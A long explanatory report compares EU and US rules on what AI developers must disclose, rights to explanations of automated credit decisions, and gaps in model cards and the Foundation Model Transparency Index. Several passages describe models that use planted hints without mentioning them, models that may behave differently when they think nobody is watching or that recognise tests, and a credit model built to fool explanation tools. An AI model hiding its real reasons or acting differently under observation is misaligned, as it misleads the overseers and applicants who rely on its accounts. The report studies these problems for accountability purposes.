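The technical file contains much more than the documents for downstream firms. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* adds the main design choices and the reasons for them, the number of data points, methods for detecting biases, the computing power used and the energy consumed. For a model with systemic risk, the file also covers evaluation results and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. If a company builds a medical assistant on someone else's model, the model's developer must tell the company roughly where the training data came from, but the disclosures listed in Annex XII do not include the developer's safety test results.

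Article 53 makes an exception for trade secrets in the duty to inform downstream firms, but not in the duty to inform the AI Office. A developer might therefore withhold from a customer a detail that it must give the regulator.

The public summary of training content follows a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. Developers list their main datasets, and most also list the most heavily used tenth of the internet domains they collected text or images from. This is more specific than the broad categories in the first Californian summaries. An illustrator could look for a website that hosts her drawings, though the summary would not show whether the developer had used a particular drawing.

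Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier do not have to prepare the technical file or the documents for downstream firms if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Publishing weights does not reveal where the training data came from or how the model performed in tests. Developers must still publish a summary of the training content, which gives some information about the data's origin but none about test results.

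The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In California, by contrast, the developer's own framework largely determines which risk tests it runs. European law therefore does more to address facts that no one has measured, because developers of systemic-risk models cannot avoid a bad result by never testing.

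Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission divides it into three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the basic documentation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the deadlines. Signatories give downstream firms the documents they need within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, and keep the documents for at least ten years after the model's release. The Code recommends publishing this documentation but doesn't require it.

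Americans and Europeans are therefore entitled to different information. Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, SB 53 requires a summary of its risk assessments, and neither requires both. Since both kinds of document usually appear online, people in either place can read both.

### How the Commission can look behind a refusal

In California, a fact missing from a published document will often be missing from the state's files too. In the EU, *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

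The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details of this access in July 2026. It can include source code, weights and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and it can match all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot study the test and prepare for the next one.

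The Act protects secrets mainly by controlling what officials do with them. *Article 78*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, separately lists trade secrets, national security interests and classified information, and requires authorities and their experts to protect all three. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A developer cannot withhold a document from the Commission merely because it contains a trade secret, but it can expect the Commission to keep the secret confidential.

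The Commission can also reject a claim of secrecy. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can set a deadline by which a company must justify the claim for each document or part of a document and briefly describe each redacted item. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose even information that is secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

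This procedure reverses the default in California, where a redaction stands until the attorney general challenges it. But it mainly covers what an accused developer and its lawyers may read in the Commission's file, and what the Commission must leave out of the public version of a decision. A journalist cannot use it to challenge a gap in a training summary.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They also let the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases.

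The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. One change, published by EUR-Lex, concerns the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission also wanted the AI Office to oversee more of the systems built on general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Articles 53, 91 or 92, so the duties and powers described here remain the same.

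### The laws compared

| Law | Grounds for withholding | Who judges them | Is the gap visible? | What the regulator sees | What a developer must say about facts nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | A redaction is; an omission from a summary is not | Published documents, incident reports and summaries on internal use | Nothing |
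| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | As in California | As in California, plus anything the new office requires by rule | Nothing |
| Illinois | The same | The developer; an auditor can criticise a redaction, and the attorney general can sue | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | Nothing |
| EU, documents for the public and downstream firms | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The developer at first; the Commission can investigate | Article 53 requires no notice of an omission | Whatever it needs to check compliance | Nothing |
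| EU, technical file for the AI Office | No trade-secret exception | The Commission | The Commission can ask for what is missing | The file and, in an evaluation, source code and weights | Energy use, which the developer may estimate |

### Do the laws have a place for facts nobody knows?

Only one provision in the four laws expressly covers a fact the developer doesn't know. Annex XI requires a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, and a developer that doesn't know the figure may base it on the computing resources used. For example, if training took 10²⁵ operations and the data centre carried out 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule of electricity, training used about 10²⁵ / (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ joules, or roughly 9 gigawatt-hours. But energy use is unknown only when nobody has metered it, and it can be estimated because it depends on computing power in a known way. There is no similar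 formula for working out why a model gave an answer.

Another item in Annex XI comes close to requiring disclosure of what nobody knows about a model. It covers the goal that the developer designed the model to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" means the weights, the developer of a credit score could answer by listing them, but the developer of a frontier model could not explain the relevance of billions of them. The item applies only "as applicable", so the frontier developer could presumably skip it, and would not have to record whether the question was irrelevant or nobody knew the answer. "Parameters" could also mean settings that engineers choose, in which case either developer could answer.

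For models with systemic risk, the technical file must also describe how the developer looks for limitations. A regulator can use this to judge how thorough the search was. But the annex does not require the developer to list the questions the search left open.

The three state laws have no provision for unknown facts. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so developers do not have to assess or report a danger that nobody could have foreseen. The ban on misleading statements helps a little. If a developer announced that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, when its tests had only failed to bring out the ability, it would be claiming more than it knew, which could be materially misleading. But the ban does not apply to a developer that avoids the subject.

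As a result, a system card may contain nothing about a dangerous ability for several reasons. The developer may have tested for it and left the result out of the summary, never tested for it, or run a test that was inconclusive. The card doesn't show that anything is missing in any of these cases. The laws require developers to indicate an omission only when they remove information they knew and had written down.

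European regulators can at least ask which explanation is right, but the Act does not make clear whether an honest "we do not know" would satisfy such a request. Article 91 allows fines for incomplete information. It would be absurd to penalise a developer for not giving an answer that no method could produce, and a court would probably read the rule as covering only information that the developer has or could obtain. The uncertainty could still tempt a company to offer a plausible explanation when it doesn't have a reliable one.

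The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than the statutes. It asks signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty, including the chance that tests missed some of what a model can do. But the Code is voluntary, and signatories explain their margins to the AI Office rather than to the public.

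### Do these laws produce good evidence?

The case for laws like SB 53 depends more on what governments can learn from many documents than on what they can learn from any one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, based its principles on "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. AI changes so fast that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for evidence. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risks, so that later policies can rest on evidence.

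The report's contributors have expertise from several sides of the subject, but some now work for organisations that the law regulates or that carry it out. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The argument has some force. Before the law, developers published frameworks voluntarily, and the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty makes the documents easier to compare, and a company that breaks a published promise now risks a penalty. The five-year rule may also let investigators recover a redacted fact after an accident.

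Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law is a first step but objects that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues, by contrast, write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The text of SB 53 supports the critics, since it gives the state no right to inspect a model or read an unredacted document. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

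Letting developers decide what to redact can also distort the evidence. Suppose that 30 per cent of risk assessments find a serious problem, and that developers publish 90 per cent of the reassuring results but only half of the bad ones. The published results would show a problem in 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63) of cases, or about 19 per cent. If the omissions were unmarked, a reader would take 19 per cent as the true rate. If developers marked every omission, the reader could see that 22 per cent of all the results were missing and work out that the true rate was between 15 and 37 per cent. Marking redactions is therefore useful even when the marks reveal nothing about the hidden results.

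An article in Lawfare proposes two changes to how state laws treat redactions. A company's economic interest in secrecy should not necessarily prevail when the public has a strong interest in learning about a catastrophic risk, and the government should have an explicit procedure for checking or contesting a redaction. The first change would separate redactions that protect public safety from those that protect commercial interests, which the laws now put under a single test of necessity. A company could still withhold a recipe for a pathogen, but it could not automatically withhold the failure of a safeguard because a competitor would like to know about it.

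The second proposal would probably do more, because a public-interest test is of little use if nobody outside the company can see what it has hidden. It need not burden developers much, since they already have to keep the unredacted information for five years. Their best objection is that a state agency's files could leak or attract hackers. Illinois lets developers require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. A state could avoid the problem by sending its officials to read the documents under the same conditions.

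## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

The laws on frontier developers entitle the public to documents about a model, but a person who wants to know why a company turned down her application has to rely on more general laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act both give people a right to reasons, whether the decision came from a simple formula or a neural network. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right for some uses of AI.

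### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness, had assessed her automatically and found her credit too poor. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing, and Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell CK more than it already had because of a trade secret.

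The credit-scoring company told CK very little, and some of that was probably wrong. It sent her a score that showed very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the phone operator had refused her because of bad credit, so it could hardly have relied on that score.

In October 2019, a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the expert also wanted details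 of at least 25 comparable people so that CK could check the explanation. An advocate general gives the EU's highest court an independent opinion before it rules.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data were used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. The complexity of the process does not excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court thought it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different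 result.

The Court also held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance like this.

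The judgment settled a long argument among lawyers. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the GDPR* that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble. The Court used the preamble to interpret a binding article. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote about it to the trade body for financial service firms.

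The Court was less clear about how CK could check what the company told her. Richard de la Tour wanted the explanation to be complete enough for her to verify that the stated method had produced the result, but the Court did not include this test in its ruling. She is entitled to a true explanation, but if the company claims secrecy, she may have to rely on the authority or a judge to find out whether it is true.

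### How much one answer reveals

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a secret formula. Each applicant starts at 2.0, loses 0.8 for every missed payment (*m*) and gains 0.03 for every month at the current address (*t*). The pass mark is 0.5.

*s* = 2.0 − 0.8*m* + 0.03*t*

An applicant with 3 missed payments and 20 months at her address scores 2.0 − 2.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, and the lender refuses her. With 2 missed payments, she would have scored 1.0 and passed. If the lender tells her this, she may be able to act on it. For instance, if she knows that her bank recorded one of the payments as missed by mistake, she can see that correcting the record would reverse the decision.

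She learns almost nothing about the formula. She doesn't find out the 0.8 or the 0.03, or even that her address counted. A lender that ignored addresses and refused everyone with more than two missed payments would give her the same answer.

Many such answers could reveal the formula. If the lender also discloses scores, three are enough, because the formula has three unknown numbers. Suppose a third applicant, with 2 missed payments and 30 months, scores 1.3. The gap between 0.2 and 1.0 is what a missed payment takes off the score, the gap between 1.0 and 1.3 is what ten more months add, and the 2.0 can be calculated from these. Without scores, a rival could still collect answers about the address. Refused applicants with 2, 3, 4 and 5 missed payments would be told that they had needed 4, 30, 57 and 84 months, so each missed payment raises the requirement by about 27 months. The rival could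 then predict almost every decision. It could not recover the scores, because multiplying every number in the formula and the pass mark by ten would change the scores but not the decisions.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used attacks of this kind to copy models behind commercial online services, in the simplest cases by solving equations like these (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs built accurate copies from explanations of what would have changed the result (*Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations*, 2020).

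Those attackers could send as many queries as they liked, but a refused applicant can ask only about her own record. In 2018, two German nonprofits asked the public to donate their reports from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, to work out how it scored people. The reports revealed some odd scores but not the formula. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for a lender to refuse an applicant one answer, though it is a much better reason to refuse a rival thousands.

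### The same answer from a neural network

The lender now replaces the formula with a neural network that it has trained on past customers' repayments. Its staff enter the applicant's record, change the 3 to a 2, and see the decision change from refusal to acceptance. They can truthfully give her the same answer as before.

It does not state the mechanism, however, and this time the lender has no formula to consult. The formula subtracts 0.8 for a missed payment, whoever the applicant is. The network may have learned to count missed payments only against people who moved recently, or to respond to some combination of facts that no engineer would think of. The test on one applicant doesn't show which of these it learned.

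How much this matters depends on the number of inputs. If the network used only the two facts in the example, with up to 12 missed payments and 600 months, there would be 7,813 possible records. The lender could test them all and get a complete table of the network's decisions, even if nobody could make sense of its weights. Adding thirty yes-or-no facts would raise the number of possible records to more than 8 trillion, and the lender could test only a tiny share of them.

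Even the simple answer becomes uncertain with a language model. If a landlord uses a chatbot to screen letters from prospective tenants, rewording a sentence without changing the facts may change the result, and the same letter may pass on one run and fail on the next. The landlord could run each version a hundred times and report how often it passed. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is a poor substitute, because models often leave out the real cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints in test questions and found that models often used them without mentioning them.

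### Counterfactual explanations

The lender's answer is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain the model's internal logic. A program looks for an altered record *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

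λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered record, *y*′ is the output the person wanted, and *d* measures how far the altered record is from the real one, *x*. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′, and so finds a small change that would have produced the desired result.

What the applicant is told can depend on the chosen definition of a small change. She would also have passed with 3 missed payments and ten more months at her address. Wachter and her co-authors suggest dividing each change by how much that fact usually varies. If missed payments typically vary by 1 and months at an address by 40, then one missed payment counts as a change of 1 and ten months as 0.25. The program's explanation would then mention her address but not her payments.

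Both answers are true, but she can act on only one, because she can wait ten months but can't undo a missed payment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that changing one fact often changes others. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, which may count against her.

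A dishonest company could also exploit counterfactual explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models whose explanations appeared to require similar changes from different groups. When they slightly altered the starting record, the program that generated the explanations found changes up to 20 times easier for some groups.

### Feature attribution

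Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. One popular method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes.

Attribution measures how much each fact contributed to a decision, while a counterfactual shows what change would reverse it. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both missed payments and a recent move. SHAP, using a person with neither as its baseline, would assign each fact half the responsibility for a refusal. A counterfactual search would find that removing either fact reverses the decision.

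Different attribution methods can also explain the same decision differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on several datasets, including one on credit. The methods often ranked different features as most important, and sometimes differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the model's output. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met this problem at work and had no principled way to resolve it.

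Even if the methods agreed, they could still be wrong. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a credit model that based its decisions on applicants' gender. The model could recognise the artificial records with which the two methods query a model, and it decided those records by a harmless fact instead. As a result, the explanations often attributed its decisions to that fact. Some methods fail even without deception. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced image models' learned weights with random numbers, and some methods produced much the same explanations as before.

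Attribution can still be useful despite these results, because a lender with full access can test it by changing the features it names and seeing how the score changes. But an applicant who receives only a list of factors cannot tell whether anyone ran that test.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders need something like attribution because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the regulation. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the regulation's official commentary lets the lender give "length of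 residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. An American notice can therefore reveal less than a European counterfactual, and a lender seldom needs to disclose a trade secret to comply.

The commentary also allows more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose those who only just passed average 2 missed payments and 5 months at their address. The applicant in the example has missed more payments but has lived at her address longer, so the notice would list only missed payments. If all applicants average half a missed payment and 60 months, she falls short by 2.0 points on payments and 1.2 on residence, and the notice could list both. Both notices are lawful, even though the formula and the applicant are the same.

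For three years, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had guidance on how these duties apply to complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) advised that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. A footnote warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it was not the real reason. For example, a lender whose algorithm marked someone down for her profession could not give "insufficient income" as the reason.

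Neither document is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew that day (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau issued a similar document, Circular 2026-03, on 5 May 2026. No second report confirms this, and the description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number may be a mistake.

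The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation, and a court could still read them as the bureau did. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes that NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticises concern fair-lending enforcement, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. Lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as accurate when the model is a neural network.

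### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice has extended this to credit scores when the company that receives the score relies on it heavily, but a decision by a loan officer who weighs the score against other evidence may still fall outside the right. Article 86 covers such cases because it applies to any decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

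High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Article 86 makes an exception for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make others. The preamble to the Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If an employee of the lender chose the 0.8 and the 0.03 by hand, the applicant might have to rely on the GDPR instead.

The organisation that uses the system must explain the decision, even if another company built the system. In a case like CK's, that organisation would be the phone operator, which may not know the formula because its supplier keeps it secret. The operator can still describe its own procedure, for example that it refuses everyone with a score under 0.5 and that no employee looks at the file. It would need the supplier's help to explain the score itself.

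AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The consolidated text of July 2026 shows no change to it. However, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus partly to delay the rules on high-risk systems, and companies may argue that the right cannot apply until those rules do.

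### Which duties a company can meet

| Duty | Secret formula that the company understands | Network with many inputs that nobody understands |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the personal data used (GDPR) | Yes | Yes |
| Say what change would have altered the result (GDPR, one possible form of explanation) | Yes | Yes, for the changes somebody tests |
| Describe the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | Yes; a court or authority decides how much the person sees | The procedure, but not the principles the network learned |
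| Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Yes, with the supplier's help if necessary | The role, and the main elements as far as tests can establish them |
| Give specific and accurate principal reasons (US) | Yes, though they depend on the method of comparison | Only if the lender can check them against the model |

A company can meet all of these duties without publishing its formula. It can explain a decision in words, and in Europe it can show the formula to a judge if it fears that the explanation would reveal too much. But if a neural network made the decision, showing the judge its weights would not explain the decision.

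No EU court has settled whether a counterfactual is enough when nobody knows the principles the network learned. The Court of Justice accepted that a counterfactual could be enough in CK's case, and it was mainly concerned that people be able to contest decisions. But it also required an explanation of the principles "actually applied" and refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

What a person must be told may have to depend on what they want to contest. A counterfactual helps an applicant whose record wrongly shows a third missed payment. It would not help her if the network had learned to use her address as a stand-in for her ethnic origin. The lender could truthfully tell her that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result, and she would have no reason to suspect that anything else had affected it.

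## What do model cards leave out, and do they say why?

A rejected loan applicant can demand the lender's reasons, but developers mostly choose which questions their model cards cover. Statutes now require frontier developers to address a few topics in the documents they publish. If a developer skips any other question, readers may never notice.

### From a short form to 319 pages

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They had in mind a short document about a model with one job. Their two examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that rates how toxic a comment is. The card would state the model's intended uses and give its error rates separately for different groups, such as older and younger women. Under the proposal, developers could leave out details of training data that were proprietary or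 subject to a confidentiality agreement, but they should at least give basic facts about which groups the data contained.

The system cards of 2026 are much longer. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose author admits to skipping parts. A chatbot has no single job, so its card has to cover a wide range of abilities and risks. Anthropic describes its July card for Claude Opus 5 as a set of pre-deployment evaluations. Developers also revise cards after publication. Two days after the June card came out, Anthropic corrected several figures that had the wrong model name.

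A model card can be long and still omit something important. The easiest way to find omissions is to compare the card with a list of questions somebody else wrote.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have used such a list since 2023 to study foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. Their index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a company's flagship model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release.

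Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from published material. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 89.4 per cent. Each company could then contest its scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Companies earn a point for publishing enough detail, whether or not anyone has verified it.

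The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. The researchers disclose that the Stanford centre that runs the index has a partnership with IBM, and say this did not affect the results.

The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Judging by the published scores, the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, to 49. But some did become much less open. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had reported as 1.2 trillion tokens the year before.

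Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned 15 per cent of the available points for describing its size, languages and other properties, compared with 25 per cent for data on how people use their models and 26 per cent for computing power. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of ability tests, but only four published results of risk tests when they released the model. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

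Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says openness "isn't sufficient for" transparency. Releasing a model's weights earns only one of the index's 100 points. The five companies that released weights averaged 50, against 35 for the other eight, but IBM accounts for most of that difference. Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek released their weights and scored 26, 31 and 32. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights.

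The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 audit of what developers disclose about the main stage of training, still used 24 of that edition's indicators.

### Does a company get credit for admitting ignorance?

No answer can cost a company points, but whether "we do not know" earns one depends on the indicator. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* sets out the rules alongside Google's answers about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Three of them treat ignorance differently:

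- **Energy used in training:** If a company can't measure or estimate the figure because another party has the information, it gets the point if it "explicitly discloses what information it lacks and why it lacks it".
- **Conditions of data workers:** The company gets the point "if the developer discloses that it is not aware of data laborer practices".
- **Overlap between training data and tests:** The company must report the overlap for every test of ability whose results it publishes. It gets nothing for saying that it did not measure it.

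Companies can also earn points by admitting that they lack certain safeguards, such as a reward scheme for people who report flaws.

The energy rule is sensible, because the answer tells readers who has the missing information. The rule on data workers is harder to defend, because a developer that never asked what its contractors pay can get the point, while one that knows they pay badly and does not disclose it gets nothing. The overlap rule gives companies a reason to measure overlap, but a company that admits it has not measured it gets the same zero as one that hides a bad result.

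None of the 100 indicators covers what a developer cannot explain about its model's behaviour, so a company could score 100 without mentioning this kind of opacity.

Companies also have little incentive to explain why they withhold something. In the index's first edition, they could earn a point on some indicators by justifying a refusal to disclose, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 2025 rules still make a few exceptions, for example when a contract forbids a company to reveal what it paid for data. But Google usually scored zero for withheld information, whether or not it gave a reason.

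### Ten gaps in Google's answers

Google's 2025 report shows its gaps more clearly than a system card would, because every company had to answer the same questions. The table classifies ten of them as far as Google's answers allow.

| Missing information | Google's explanation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The largest public datasets it trained on | Details could help attackers poison the data or breach privacy | Security secrecy, probably mixed with proprietary opacity |
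| The companies that licensed data to it | None | Unexplained |
| The amount of training data | None | Unexplained |
| The computing operations in the final training run | Rivals could learn its approach, and attackers could reverse-engineer the model | Mainly proprietary opacity |
| The energy used in training | Precise, consistent measurement is not yet feasible, and no standard method exists | Unmeasured, or measured and withheld |
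| The cost of building the model | The figure is confidential and could expose its plans to competitors | Proprietary opacity |
| The names of outside groups that tested the model before release | None | Unexplained |
| The overlap between training data and tests | None, though it describes how it filters the data | Unexplained; possibly unmeasured |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat its tests of safeguards | Safety and security | Security secrecy |
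| Risk test results with and without safety training | None; it compares versions of the model instead | Unexplained; possibly unmeasured |

Google gave a reason for five of the ten gaps. It presumably knows who licensed data to it, how much data it used and who tested the model, so a lack of measurement doesn't explain those three gaps. Readers cannot tell whether Google has figures for the overlap or the effect of safety training.

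Many other gaps are harder to notice because the developer doesn't acknowledge them. Wan and colleagues counted 30 answers in which Google acknowledged not disclosing something. But Google missed 59 points, so it fell short in at least 29 other answers without acknowledging it. When the researchers asked for the model's basic properties, for example, Google began with "Yes" and then left out the model's size.

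The reasons Google did give are not equally convincing. Attackers poison training data by planting harmful text where a developer will collect it, and a detailed list of sources could show them where to plant it. It is much harder to see how an attacker could use the total number of training operations, which the index asks for only to one significant figure. In its explanation, Google puts more weight on competitors than on attackers.

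Google's explanation about energy rests on the mistaken assumption that only a precise figure is useful. The index accepts estimates, and both IBM and Writer disclosed their energy use. Google also trained the model on its own hardware, so it could not say that a cloud provider had the information.

Other companies give even less specific reasons. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. That may be true of all 27, but the sentence does not explain what a competitor would gain from any of them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which likewise describes the training data as a "proprietary mix". The card does list the types of source in the mix, which earned Anthropic a point.

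### What three common phrases tell a reader

When a company writes "We do not disclose," readers learn that it has decided not to publish something, but not whether it knows the answer. Google wrote "We do not disclose this" about the mix of languages in its training data, and it may have a full breakdown or may never have made one. Readers also can't tell from the phrase whether the reason is commercial or related to security. A more useful sentence would be "We have this figure and are withholding it because competitors could use it."

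**"We did not test."** This is usually the most informative of the three, because readers learn from it that the developer has no result of its own. If a developer writes that it did not test its chatbot in Welsh, a Welsh council knows to test it in Welsh before using it. The admission does not show that the chatbot works badly in Welsh, or that nobody else has tested it. There may also be no reliable test. A developer that did not test whether its model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching may have had no good way to do so.

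When a developer writes "we found no evidence" in a model card, readers can infer that it looked, but not how hard. It could have tried to make the model misbehave ten times or ten thousand times. The phrase is of little use unless the developer also describes the tests, gives the number of attempts and reports whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Even then, a clean result does not prove that the model is safe.

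Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties", which roughly means no new signs that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The word "new" makes this a comparison with earlier models, so a reader who wants to know about the old concerns has to look in the earlier cards.

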